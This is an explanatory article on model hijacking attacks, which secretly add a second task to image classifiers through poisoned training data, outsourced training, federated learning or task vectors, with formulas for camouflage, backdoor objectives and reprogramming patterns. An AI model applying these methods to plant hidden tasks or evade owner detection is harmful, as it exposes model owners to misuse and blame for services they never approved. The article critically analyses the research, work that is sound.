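# Model hijacking attacks through outsourced training and reused pre-trained models

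## What model hijacking is and where the supply chain lets it in

A model hijacking attack makes a machine learning model perform a second task without its owner's knowledge, while still performing its intended task. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) described the first such attack in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* and presented it at the NDSS security symposium in 2022. They targeted an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list.

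Attackers hijack a model through its supply chain. Training takes expensive hardware, specialist staff and a lot of labelled data, so the firm that runs a model (the model owner) has often paid an outside firm to train it, downloaded it ready-made, or trained it on data that strangers collected. The outside firm, the publisher of the downloaded model or the people who collected the data can secretly add a second task to the model.

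### Two tasks in one model

The original task is the one the owner wants and pays for, and the hijacking task is a different one that the attacker wants the same model to perform. A recurring example in the literature is an ordinary image classifier that an attacker turns into a face recogniser for pornographic films. The owner sees a working classifier, while the attacker sends it film stills and learns from its answers who is in them.

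A classifier can output only the classes it has, so the attacker must encode the hijacking task's answers in those classes. Salem and colleagues do this with a label mapping, a table that pairs each class of the hijacking task with a class of the original task. In one of their tests, the original dataset is CIFAR-10, 60,000 small photographs in ten classes from airplane to truck, and the hijacking dataset is MNIST, 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They pair the classes by position, regardless of meaning, so the digit 3 maps to "cat". During training, the model learns to classify suitably altered images of 3s as cats. Later, the attacker sends the deployed model another altered 3, gets "cat" back, and looks it up in the table. Anyone reading the service's logs sees an input image and the label "cat".

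Salem and colleagues name two harms, the first of which concerns accountability. The model runs under the owner's name, so the owner can be blamed for an illegal or unethical service that someone else is running on it. Besides the face recogniser, they give the example of a classifier that guesses people's sexuality from their faces. *Vera Verto* (2024), a paper on hijacking between different kinds of data, treats accountability as the main threat. *SnatchML* (2024), a study of hijacking without access to training, adds the reverse case, in which the owner deliberately runs a forbidden task on a model that looks compliant, so an owner's claim to have been hijacked may be false.

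The other harm is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs an application on a model that someone else hosts and pays for. Salem and colleagues quote Google's European hosting prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, and *Vera Verto* gives $0.992 to $2.48 an hour for one Nvidia V100 chip. These sums are small for anyone but a heavy user, and the attacker saves money only if the attack costs less than the hosting would.

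For an attack to count as successful, Salem and colleagues set four requirements:

1. The hijacked model does the original task about as well as a clean model, or better.
2. The attacker camouflages the hijacking dataset so that it looks like the original dataset.
3. The hijacked model classifies camouflaged samples correctly for the hijacking task.
4. The hijacked model does little better than guess on hijacking samples that lack the camouflage.

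A model is hijacked when it performs well on both its original task and the hijacking task. Camouflage helps the attacker avoid detection, and it matters most where the owner can inspect the poisoned data. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) omits it because the attacker runs the whole training and never has to show the hijacking data to anyone.

### Poisoning, backdoors and hijacking

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples to alter what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it by this method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so the term covers hijacking through training data, even though the hijacker's purpose is unusual. Salem and colleagues define poisoning by its aim, which they take to be ruining the model's accuracy. A hijacker has nearly the opposite aim, because the model must still perform its original task.

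A backdoor is a planted rule: when a trigger such as a white square in the corner appears in the input, the model gives an output of the attacker's choosing. Ge, Wang and colleagues, in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Network by Analyzing Training Data* (2024), write the objective for training a backdoored model $f$ as

$$\min_f \; \ell(f(x), y) + \ell(f(T(x)), y_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), $x$ is an ordinary input with correct label $y$, $T(x)$ is the same input with the trigger on it, and $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen class. An objective for hijacking has the same shape:

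$$\min_f \; \ell(f(x), y) + \ell(f(c(x_h)), m(y_h))$$

where $x_h$ is a hijacking sample with label $y_h$, $c$ is whatever alteration the attacker makes to it, and $m$ is the label mapping. Now let the hijacking samples be ordinary inputs, let the alteration be the trigger, and let $m$ send everything to $y_t$. The hijacking objective turns into the backdoor objective. This is the sense in which Salem and colleagues call a backdoor a specific instance of hijacking. It is a very thin task, though. Every triggered input gets the same reply, so the reply tells the attacker nothing about the input. In a full hijack the reply has to vary with the content, which means the model has to hold features that tell the hijacking classes apart.

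"Hijacking" also refers to some attacks that do not give the model a second task. Ge and colleagues apply the word to CleanSheet, an attack that uses knowledge of part of the training data to build triggers that push inputs into a chosen class. Its success rate measures misclassifications, so it cannot be compared with accuracy on a second task. *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSHI, which poisons only the validation set, the held-out data an owner uses to compare candidate models, so that the owner picks a worse or slower one.

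### How a model changes hands

An owner who outsources training gives up the most control. He et al. describe a company that hands its data to a third-party trainer. The trainer mixes in a hijacking dataset, trains the model for both the company's task and the hijacking task, and delivers a model that passes the company's accuracy check. Once the company puts the model online, the trainer queries it like any other customer.

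An attacker who uploads a model to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download pre-trained models, has the same control and also chooses the data for the original task. The attacker advertises the model only for that task. However, the attacker can't choose the victim and has to rely on someone downloading the model, deploying it, and letting outsiders query it.

An attacker who supplies only data has much less control. In the attack by Salem and colleagues, the attacker contributes some of the training examples and the owner trains the model. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) study distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones and make training quick. Their attacker publishes such a set, and the owner uses it to fine-tune (train further) a pre-trained model. The attacker does not know the model's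 architecture, parameters or training algorithm and cannot interfere with the training run. But because the owner uses the distilled set to save computing time, the attacker controls all of the fine-tuning data, whereas a contributor to a pooled dataset would control only part of it. In their tests, fifty samples per class were enough for the attack to work.

Federated learning spreads training over many participants, called clients, who keep their data to themselves. In each round, a central server sends the current global model to some of the clients. Each of them trains it on their own data and sends back the changes to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The server averages these changes and updates the global model. A malicious client therefore controls the data it trains on and the updates it sends, and can read the global model in any round where the server picks that client.

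Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, simulated 50 clients, with five active in each of 200 rounds. They found that poisoning worked badly. They mounted the poisoning attacks at round 150, and honest updates in later rounds undid the effect. With CIFAR-10 as the original task and nine of the MNIST digits as the hijacking task, accuracy on the digits ended at around 10%, about the same as guessing. An attacker who poisoned repeatedly might do better, because NIST notes that most backdoors planted through client updates fade if the compromised clients do not take part regularly.

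Li and colleagues' own attack, HijackFL, reached 92.75% on the same pair of tasks without poisoning anything. It needs access to the model but no influence over it. The malicious client behaves honestly and uses its copy of the model to compute one pattern of pixels for each hijacking class. To classify an image, it adds each pattern in turn, queries the model once per pattern, and compares the scores.

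Users can also download a task vector, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and add it to their own copy of the model to give it the new skill. In one experiment in *BADTV* (2025), a vector for classifying EuroSAT satellite images also gave the model the ability to read house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Accuracy on the house numbers stayed above 80% as the user added more clean vectors for other tasks.

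The table sets out what the attacker controls in each case. Its columns roughly follow the capabilities by which NIST classifies attackers.

| Route | Training data | Training run | Weights | Queries to the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | Gets the owner's data, adds the hijacking dataset | All of it | Sets all of them | Yes |
| Download from a model hub | Chooses all of it | All of it | Sets all of them, though the owner may retrain | Yes |
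| Data pooled from several suppliers | Supplies a share | None | None | Yes |
| Third-party distilled dataset | Makes the whole fine-tuning set | None | None | Yes |
| Federated learning | One client's data | One client's part in some rounds | Reads them, proposes changes | Yes |
| Third-party task vector | The data behind the vector | The training of the vector | Sets the part that the owner adds | Yes |
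| No place in the supply chain | None | None | None | Yes |

Every row ends in "yes" because an attacker can't use a planted task without access to the model. If the owner runs the model strictly in-house, an outside trainer gains nothing from the hijack unless someone inside sends the queries.

### What a query gives back

Access to queries comes in grades. A classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax formula turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of a model with $C$ classes into probabilities,

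$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the class with the highest probability is the answer. A service with label-only output returns the name of that class and nothing else. Others return the probabilities or the logits. For an attacker those two are nearly equivalent, since the logarithm of each probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for all classes.

Label-only output puts a hard limit on the hijacking task. Suppose the original task has $C$ classes and the hijacking task has $K$. Each query brings back one of $C$ names. The attacker's decoding table has one entry per name, so it can point to at most $C$ different hijacking classes. With $q$ queries about the same input there are at most $C^q$ possible sequences of answers, even if the attacker picks each query in the light of the answer before. Telling all $K$ classes apart therefore requires

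$$C^q \geq K$$

An attacker might hijack a ten-class model to classify GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. One query distinguishes at most 10 signs and two distinguish at most 100, so the attacker needs at least two. If all 43 signs were equally common, an attacker using a single query could be right at most 10/43 of the time, or 23%. Real sign data are uneven, which raises that ceiling. The attacker could get around the limit by doing part of the classification separately before choosing what to send, but then the hijacked model would no longer be doing the whole task.

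In practice, two queries have achieved far less than the theoretical limit. Salem and colleagues tried a two-step attack in which the first query returns a group of hijacking classes, the attacker adds a coloured square that stands for that group, and the second query returns the class within it. In a test with MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, accuracy on the hijacking task fell below 30%. Their ordinary one-query attack reaches 99% with the same datasets, so the loss comes from the two-step scheme itself.

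Logits remove the limit on the number of cases, because ten real numbers can encode far more than ten. He and colleagues assume the attacker sees the logits and keeps a small private layer that converts the model's ten scores into 43. An owner who returns only labels would block that conversion.

### Measuring a hijack

Nearly all the papers report two measures, utility and attack success rate (ASR). Utility is the hijacked model's accuracy on the original task, which researchers compare with a clean model's accuracy on the same test data. ASR is the hijacked model's accuracy on test data from the hijacking task, after any alteration the attack requires. An ASR is hard to interpret without the number of classes, because guessing among ten equally common classes would score 10%.

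He and colleagues use ratios instead. Their camouflage ratio (CR) divides the hijacked model's accuracy on the original task by that of a clean model. Their exploitability ratio (ER) does the same for the hijacking task. In one test they trained ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, with GTSRB as the original task and SVHN, which has ten classes, as the hijacking task. The hijacked model scored 90.82% on the signs and 91.82% on the house numbers. Clean ResNet-34 models, each trained for a single task, scored 91.35% and 95.64%. Hence

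$$\text{CR} = \frac{90.82}{91.35} = 99.42\% \qquad \text{ER} = \frac{91.82}{95.64} = 96.01\%$$

The paper describes the denominator of the exploitability ratio confusingly, at one point as a benign model's accuracy on the original dataset. But dividing by the clean traffic-sign score would give 100.5%, and the paper reports 96.01%, so the denominator is the accuracy of a clean model trained for the hijacking task.

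An exploitability ratio can make an attack on a hard task look more accurate than it is. A clean ResNet-34 gets only 62.07% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, so a ratio of 90% would mean the hijacked model is right about 56% of the time. None of the four measures accounts for how well a clean model would do the hijacking task if the attacker changed only the inputs or reinterpreted the outputs. HijackFL's 92.75% came from a model that nobody had tampered with, so a high ASR alone does not show that tampering with the training had any effect.

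## What an untouched model can already be made to do

A hijacking attack on a model's training should be judged by how much it improves on the accuracy an attacker can already get from a clean model by altering its inputs or reinterpreting its outputs.

### One pattern around every input

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, perform new tasks by changing only the input. The attacker places a small image from the new task in the middle of a larger one and fills the border with a pattern of coloured pixels, called the adversarial program, which is the same for every image. A label mapping then converts the classifier's output into an answer to the new task.

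To find the pattern, the attacker needs the model's weights, because they have to calculate how each pixel of the border affects the output. Let $\tilde{x}_h$ be the small image centred in an otherwise empty large one. The altered input is

$$c(x_h) = \tilde{x}_h + \tanh(W \odot M)$$

$W$ holds one adjustable number for each colour value of each pixel. The mask $M$ is zero in the centre, so the pattern leaves the small image alone, and tanh keeps the pattern within the range of values the model accepts. The attacker then solves

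$$\min_W \; -\log p\big(m(y_h) \mid c(x_h)\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the clean model's probability for $m(y_h)$, the class that the label mapping pairs with the correct answer. The last term discourages large values, which reduces overfitting. Without it, this is the second half of the hijacking objective from the previous section, except that the attacker now adjusts the input and leaves the model alone.

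The first new task was to count the white squares, from one to ten, in a small image. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the numbers, so "white shark" meant three and "ostrich" meant ten. Six networks scored 97.6% to 99.99% on this task, 95.0% to 97.5% on MNIST, and 58.6% to 69.1% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. Elsayed and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 result close to that of a typical fully connected network, a simple design with no layers made for images.

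The second task did not need to resemble the first. When Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits, accuracy stayed at about 97%. Training seemed to matter a great deal. The same search reached only 10.3% to 45.4% accuracy on MNIST for five of the six networks with random weights, and 93.3% for the sixth, a 50-layer ResNet. They suspected that the random weights might simply be badly scaled.

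They were probably right. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) looked at batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales the values passing through a network using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so with the usual default settings these layers have no effect. Englert and Lazić set the averages by passing one batch of 50 random-noise images through each network, kept the weights random, and then searched for a program. They also combined the images differently, and in their most successful set-up they blended the digit over the whole pattern at 4.6% of the mix. Six random networks averaged between 72.0% and 91.8% accuracy on MNIST. The lowest average came from a 152-layer ResNet, which had been no better than guessing in the 2018 tests.

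They also proved a version of this for a two-layer network, whose output is

$$N(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)$$

with random weights $w_j$ and $a_j$. Suppose the second task is to tell noisy copies of a pattern $\phi$ from noisy copies of its negative, $-\phi$. A neuron with $a_j\, w_j \cdot \phi > 0$ pushes the total towards the right answer, and the rest push it the wrong way. If the network has no more neurons than input values, the attacker can find a single fixed pattern $p$ for which $w_j \cdot p$ is zero for every helpful neuron and strongly negative for every unhelpful one. Adding $p$ to each input damps the unhelpful neurons. For large enough inputs, and within limits on how noisy the copies are, expected accuracy comes as close to 100% as the attacker likes. Training can take this ability away: Englert and Lazić proved that after indefinite training on one kind of cleanly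 separated data, there are tasks on which no program does much better than guessing.

Reprogramming therefore does not depend on what the model has learned. Much of the performance seems to come from the pattern, which Englert and Lazić tuned on 60,000 labelled digits.

### Matching scores instead of changing inputs

*SnatchML* needs no optimisation at all, and the attacker sends ordinary, unaltered inputs. To recognise faces with an emotion classifier, for example, the attacker:

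1. collects at least one labelled photograph of each person of interest;
2. sends these reference photographs to the model and stores its outputs;
3. sends the unknown photograph and measures how far its output lies from each stored one;
4. answers with the name attached to the nearest.

For references $x_1, \dots, x_K$ with labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$, the answer for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \ell_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \; \delta\big(\zeta(x_i), \zeta(x)\big)$$

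where $\zeta$ is the output the attacker reads and $\delta$ is a measure of distance, such as ordinary straight-line distance. An outside customer can use at most the logits. Someone who holds the model can also use its features, the values in one of its inner layers, so the results for features mostly concern an owner who misuses their own model.

Suppose an attacker wants to use a three-class emotion classifier to tell four people apart, and the photograph to be identified gives the logits (1.7, −0.6, 0.1).

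| Reference | Happy | Sad | Angry | Distance from the unknown photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.58 |
| Person B | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Person C | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.04 |
| Person D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.79 |

The distance to B is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.44$, so the attacker answers B. The label "happy" alone would not have separated A from B. The attacker has also distinguished more people than the model has classes, which would be impossible with a single query if the model returned only a label. The attacker may not need every score. In tests on a model with 1,000 classes, accuracy levelled off once the attacker had the 100 highest logits.

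The researchers ran their own models on Amazon's cloud service and tried the method on faces, X-rays, heart recordings and speech. To get an upper bound, they trained the same kind of network openly on both tasks. The table gives their main results, with a dash where the paper gives no upper bound.

| Original task | Hijacking task | Accuracy | Guessing | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion from a face | Which of 85 people | Over 40% | 1.2% | Up to 98% |
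| Emotion from a face | Which of 40 people (Olivetti photographs) | Over 60% | 2.5% | – |
| Gender or ethnicity | Age, in six groups | 29–45% | 17% | 62–68% |
| Age or gender | Ethnicity, in five groups | 27–42% | 20% | 70–77% |
| Age or ethnicity | Gender | 53–63% | 50% | 84–88% |
| Pneumonia or healthy, from an X-ray | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | Up to 78% | 50% | – |
| Type of heartbeat, from an ECG | Which of 90 people | 30% | 1.1% | – |
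| Normal or abnormal heartbeat | Type of heartbeat, in five groups | 59–79% | 20% | Up to 98% |
| Type of heartbeat, from an ECG | Which of ten digits someone is speaking | 23–26% | 10% | – |

*SnatchML* gives the chance level for the 90 people as 0.11%, but one in 90 is 1.1%. The attack is therefore about 27 times better than guessing, rather than the 270 times implied by the printed figure.

The two main results on faces are also less reliable than they look. They come from the best-performing network, a small convolutional one. In a later table, the same type of network identifies people in the emotion dataset 29.8% of the time from logits and 32.9% from features, and people in the Olivetti photographs 31.9% and 56.4% of the time. An outsider who sees only logits should probably expect to identify about 30% of people correctly in either set. That is still far above chance, and a list of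 the five most likely people would be more useful than one name.

The attack came close to failing on gender, scoring between 53% and 61% from logits alone, compared with 50% for random guessing. On pneumonia, the result depended heavily on the network. Using logits, the attack scored 76% with one network and 54% with two others.

The guessing column assumes that all classes are equally common. Most heartbeats in an ordinary recording are normal, so answering "normal" every time could score far more than 20% on the five heartbeat types. The attack's 59–79% on heartbeats may therefore reflect little or no hijacking. Guessing also does well on spoken digits when the attacker may name five candidates. The attack then includes the right digit 61% to 64% of the time, but any five of the ten digits would include it half the time.

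Results near 100% on two further sets of faces mean little. For one set, the researchers used an image generator to add emotional expressions to neutral photographs of nine celebrities. The other set shows 47 computer-generated people. In both sets, pictures of the same person may be so alike that almost any comparison method would match them.

It is also unclear how many reference images the attacker had. The formula uses one per class, but the examples for age and ethnicity include several neighbours from the same group. A large labelled collection makes nearest-neighbour matching much stronger, whatever model produces the scores.

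### Spare capacity or a random projection

*SnatchML* offers two explanations. One is spare capacity. Networks usually have more parameters than their task requires, and the extra ones may learn features useful for other tasks, such as whether a person wears glasses, which an emotion classifier doesn't need. To test this, the researchers varied the width of four networks from a quarter to two and a half times the normal size. Wider networks usually identified people better, but the gains were modest. The small convolutional network improved by around 13% and then levelled off, and MobileNet, a compact design for phones, gained at most 6%.

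*Vera Verto* tested the same idea on its own attack, which poisons the training data. The researchers hijacked a multilayer perceptron, a simple network that scored only 53% on its original task, which they took to mean it had no spare capacity. The attack worked about as well as on stronger networks. This is only mild evidence against the spare-capacity explanation, since a perceptron may have plenty of parameters and still do badly on photographs because its design is poorly suited to them.

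The other explanation is random projection, and it applies when the two tasks have nothing in common. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, it is possible to project a set of points from a space with many dimensions into one with far fewer while changing the distances between them only slightly. For $N$ points and a suitable random projection $A$,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \le \lVert Au-Av\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

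holds for every pair $u, v$ if the new space has on the order of $\log N / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions. Two similar photographs would then produce similar outputs even if the network had learned nothing. The lemma covers linear projections and networks are not linear, as the researchers acknowledge. They point to a proof by Giryes and colleagues that deep networks with random weights also preserve much of the geometry of their inputs, and pull similar points together more than dissimilar ones.

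They then ran the attack on a small convolutional network with random weights. They identified the people in the emotion dataset, CK+, 67% of the time from the network's features and 47% of the time from its logits. The column headings in that table read "trained on CK+", but the caption describes the network as randomly initialised. Its 48% accuracy on emotions fits the caption, since trained versions exceed 90%. The attack on the trained network scored lower, with 33% from features and 30% from logits. If both tests used the same photographs, training on emotions made people harder to recognise, which makes sense because a good emotion classifier should give the same answer for any two people who are smiling. The attack's success on this dataset would then be no evidence that emotion classifiers learn identity.

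If the network mostly preserves distances, the attacker could skip it and compare the photographs pixel by pixel. *SnatchML* does not report this comparison, which is the most important one. Pixel matching would probably do well on the emotion dataset, because its pictures come from short video clips in which the same person moves from a neutral face to an expressive one.

A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet reached 91% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-100 from its logits, while a random network reached 30% and 2.3%. The two networks differ in design and in how many logits they return, so the gap is not all due to training. Still, a model that has learned from a wide range of photographs probably contributes something that raw pixels lack, though how much is unknown without a comparison with raw pixels on these tasks.

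### A separate pattern for each class

HijackFL, the federated-learning attack by Li and colleagues, also changes the input, but with a separate pattern, called a cloak, for each hijacking class. Before finding the cloaks, the attacker matches each hijacking class to an original class. They send the model equal numbers of images from each hijacking class and count how many the model assigns to each original class. They match the pair with the highest count first, then the pair with the next highest count among the remaining classes. They leave one original class unmatched to serve as a "no". In one test, which used a CIFAR-10 classifier to recognize traffic signs, this method reached 75.45% accuracy, compared with 43.85% for pairing classes by position.

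Next, the attacker needs a target for each original class. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until the model assigns it to class $y$ with a probability of at least 99%. The features of that image, taken just before the model's final layer, are the target $\Phi_y$. A cloak $\delta_h$ for hijacking class $h$ then has to move images of that class towards its target. The attacker blends image and cloak in equal parts, $x \oplus \delta_h = 0.5x + 0.5\delta_h$, and solves

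$$\min_{\delta_h} \; \lVert \Phi(x_h \oplus \delta_h) - \Phi_y \rVert + 1.2\, \lVert \Phi(x_o \oplus \delta_h) - \Phi_{\text{no}} \rVert$$

where $\Phi(\cdot)$ gives the features of an image, $x_h$ is an image of class $h$, and $x_o$ is an image of any other hijacking class. With the first term alone, the cloak could swamp the image. The model would answer $y$ whatever lay underneath, and the attacker would learn nothing. The second term sends all other images to the "no" class, so each query works like a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture shows a 3.

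Accuracy ranged from 67% to 93% over four pairs of tasks with ResNet-18 as the target, and from 51% to 62% with MobileNet-V2. Li and colleagues also tried a single cloak for all classes, which they treat as a test of adversarial reprogramming. Its accuracy was 11% to 12%, about the same as guessing. This is weak evidence against reprogramming in general, because they optimised each cloak for 100 iterations on images 32 pixels wide, while Elsayed and colleagues ran at least 60,000 steps with a border that filled most of an image 299 pixels wide.

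HijackFL needs a close copy of the deployed model, and cloaks from early training rounds worked less well on the final model. A malicious client has such a copy. If the owner deploys a public model unchanged, anyone can get one, so the attack may be easier against reused models than against the federated ones that Li and colleagues studied.

The 92.75% result for handwritten digits also lacks a simple control, a linear classifier trained on the same labelled digits that the attacker used to tune the cloaks. The nine cloaks, each 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, contain 27,648 adjustable numbers, exactly as many as the weights of a linear classifier for the same nine digits. The paper compares the attack only with poisoning attacks, so it does not show how much the hijacked model contributes to the result.

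### Whether the attacker saves any money

Salem and colleagues and *Vera Verto* support their arguments about parasitic computing with hosting prices of $0.11 to $2.48 an hour, and prices in 2026 are in the same range. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI pricing* and *Agent Platform pricing* both list $1.375 an hour for hosting an image classifier, and the latter lists $1.10 with a long commitment. At $1.375 an hour, hosting a classifier continuously for a month costs about $1,000.

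An attacker with a small task has cheaper choices. Hugging Face's *Machine Learning At Your Service* advertises hosting from $0.06 an hour, billed by the minute, or about $44 a month. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* gives a minimum of $0.032 an hour for one processor core and $0.50 for a graphics chip. A classifier for handwritten digits is small enough for the cheapest of these, and an ordinary laptop would run it for free. Hijacking a model could therefore save tens of dollars a month for most of the tasks in these papers, before subtracting the attacker's own costs.

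Adversarial reprogramming is the best of these methods for an attacker. Englert and Lazić took 30 to 90 minutes to find a program on a desktop computer with two graphics chips, which would cost roughly $0.50 to $1.50 at Hugging Face's lowest rate. After that, the attacker only has to add the program to each input and look up the output in the label mapping, while the owner's hardware runs the model. Elsayed and colleagues imagine an attacker who creates spam accounts by making the classifier in an online photo service solve captchas, the picture puzzles that block automated sign-ups. But finding the program requires the model's weights and thousands of labelled examples, and the attacker could use those examples to train a small model instead. On CIFAR-10 they would lose little accuracy by doing so, if the reprogrammed network is only about as good as a simple fully connected one.

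*SnatchML* takes very little computation per query, because it compares just a few hundred rows of scores. Its weakness is that comparing the images themselves might work as well, without any queries. HijackFL needs one query per class, so reading a single digit takes nine queries, and the attacker would pay for all nine on a service that charges by the query.

The attacks that poison the training data have a worse problem. In the attack by Salem and colleagues, the attacker must camouflage every image before sending it. To get an answer from a ResNet-18, they have to run their own network, which has two four-layer encoders and a four-layer decoder. Salem and colleagues point out that the same network can be used against several models with the same original task, so the attacker doesn't have to train a new one for each model, but they still have to run it for every query.

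In *Vera Verto*, the attacker wants an image classifier to sort text, such as restaurant reviews by their star rating. They first fine-tune BERT on this task, using a language model much larger than the ResNet-18 they are attacking. They then remove BERT's last layer, convert its output into an image, and send the image to the hijacked model. BERT could have rated the reviews by itself with its last layer in place, so the attacker does nearly all of the computing. The hijacked models also scored between one and four points lower than a text classifier trained directly on the task.

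Parasitic computing could still save an attacker money if the service were free and the second task needed a model too large to host cheaply, but none of these experiments involves such a case. An attacker who wants the owner to take the blame may be willing to pay for the hijack, so the cost matters much less to them.

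## Hiding the second task in the training data

An attacker who only supplies data can't choose the owner's model, see its weights or take part in its training, so the model can learn the hijacking task only from labelled examples that the owner accepts.

The simplest method is to add the hijacking dataset unaltered, under new labels. To make a CIFAR-10 classifier recognize digits, the attacker uses the label mapping to relabel every 0 as "airplane", every 1 as "automobile" and so on, then submits the digits with the photographs. Salem and colleagues call this the naive attack. They added 40,000 digits to the 50,000 training photographs, and the hijacked model classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. Its accuracy on photographs was 89.2%, half a percentage point below a clean model's. A network can learn a "cat" class that contains both cats and 3s, probably because the two kinds of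 image look too different to interfere much with each other.

The same difference makes the attack easy to notice. An owner who opens the folder of cats will find thousands of white 3s on black backgrounds. Salem developed the attack at CISPA, a German security research centre. In CISPA's article *How attackers can hijack machine learning models* (2022), he explains that ordinary poisoning is usually easy to detect because the altered data look different and the model gets worse at its original task. A naive hijack barely affects the original task, so the attacker only has to disguise the images.

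### Blending two images into one

In the Chameleon attack, Salem and colleagues disguise each hijacking image as one of the owner's. The attacker needs a set of cover images that resemble the owner's data, which the paper calls the hijackee dataset. A network called the Camouflager takes a cover image $x_o$ and a hijacking image $x_h$ and produces a camouflaged sample $x_c$:

$$x_c = D\big(E_o(x_o) \,\|\, E_h(x_h)\big)$$

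The encoder $E_o$ compresses the cover image into a list of numbers, and a separate encoder $E_h$ does the same for the hijacking image. The decoder $D$ joins the two lists end to end and builds a new image from them.

The attacker trains all three parts together, using two losses. The visual loss adds up the differences in pixels between the camouflaged sample and its cover. The semantic loss adds up the differences in features between the camouflaged sample and the hijacking image. To get these features, $F$, the attacker runs each image through an existing classifier, MobileNetV2, and reads the values in its second-to-last layer. The full objective is

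$$\min \; \lVert x_c - x_o \rVert_1 + \lVert F(x_c) - F(x_h) \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences.

The best output would be the cover image if the attacker minimized only the visual loss, and the hijacking image if they minimized only the semantic loss. The attacker can keep both losses fairly small at once because image networks are very sensitive to faint patterns that people hardly notice, so small changes to many pixels can change the features a lot.

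In each pass through the data, the attacker pairs cover images with hijacking images at random, so the Camouflager learns to hide any digit in any photograph. This training does not use the owner's model. The attacker assumes that whatever network the owner trains can also detect the features that MobileNetV2 detects. An attacker with access to the owner's model could use it in place of MobileNetV2.

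### Following one digit

Suppose the attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to recognise handwritten digits, and takes a 3 from MNIST.

1. The label mapping pairs the classes by position, so 3 goes with "cat".
2. The attacker picks a cover image, such as a photograph of a ship, and runs both images through the Camouflager. The output looks like a ship with some odd marks on it, but to MobileNetV2 its features resemble those of a 3.
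3. The attacker labels this image "cat" and adds it to the training data, together with thousands of others made the same way.
4. The owner trains a ResNet-18 on everything. From the ordinary photographs it learns what cats look like, and from the camouflaged samples it learns to answer "cat" when it finds the features of a 3, whatever the picture shows.
5. Once the model is online, the attacker has a new digit to read. They blend it with any cover image, perhaps a truck, and send the result to the model.
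6. The model returns "cat". The attacker looks this up in the label mapping and reads off 3.

The camouflage is also necessary for using the second task. When Salem and colleagues gave the hijacked model ordinary digits without camouflage, it got about 10% right, the same as guessing. A customer who happened to upload a handwritten 3 would therefore not discover the second task.

The label in step 3 is a weak point, because the picture shows a ship but is labelled "cat". If the attacker pairs images at random when making the poisoned data, as they do when training the Camouflager, the label will match the picture only about one time in ten. About 36,000 of 40,000 camouflaged samples would then look mislabelled, and those 36,000 make up 40% of the training set. An owner who checked twenty images at random would find about eight wrong labels. Salem and colleagues tested whether the camouflaged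 samples resemble the original photographs, but not whether anyone would notice the labels.

The attacker could avoid this by hiding every 3 in a photograph of a cat, but then the model could get the label right from the cat alone and would have little reason to learn the features of a 3. The attacker also couldn't choose a matching cover at query time, because they wouldn't have identified the digit yet.

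### When the two datasets look alike

Classifying digits is an easy task to hide. Salem and colleagues also tried a harder one using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They made eight classes from three yes-or-no attributes: whether the person is wearing heavy makeup, is smiling, and has their mouth slightly open. When they hid this task in a CIFAR-10 classifier with the Chameleon attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 65.7%, compared with 80.0% for the naive attack.

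They suggest that faces are harder because they contain more detail than digits and are more like the CIFAR-10 photographs. If a face and its cover image already have similar features, the semantic loss is small even when the Camouflager just copies the cover. The Camouflager then gains little by adding traces of the face, so the owner's model has little to learn from.

The Adverse Chameleon attack adds a third loss, which rewards the Camouflager for moving the features away from those of the cover image:

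$$\min \; \lVert x_c - x_o \rVert_1 + \lVert F(x_c) - F(x_h) \rVert_1 - \lVert F(x_c) - F(x_o) \rVert_1$$

The effect is easiest to see with a single feature. Say its value is 4 for the cover image and 5 for the face, and write $f$ for its value in the camouflaged sample. For $f$ between 4 and 5, the semantic loss is $5 - f$, so raising $f$ by 0.1 saves 0.1. With the third loss the total is

$$(5 - f) - (f - 4) = 9 - 2f$$

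and the same step saves 0.2. The pull towards the face is twice as strong. Above 5 the two terms cancel and the total stays at −1, so the Camouflager has no reason to push the feature any further. The third loss therefore does much the same as doubling the weight of the semantic loss. Salem and colleagues don't report trying that simpler change.

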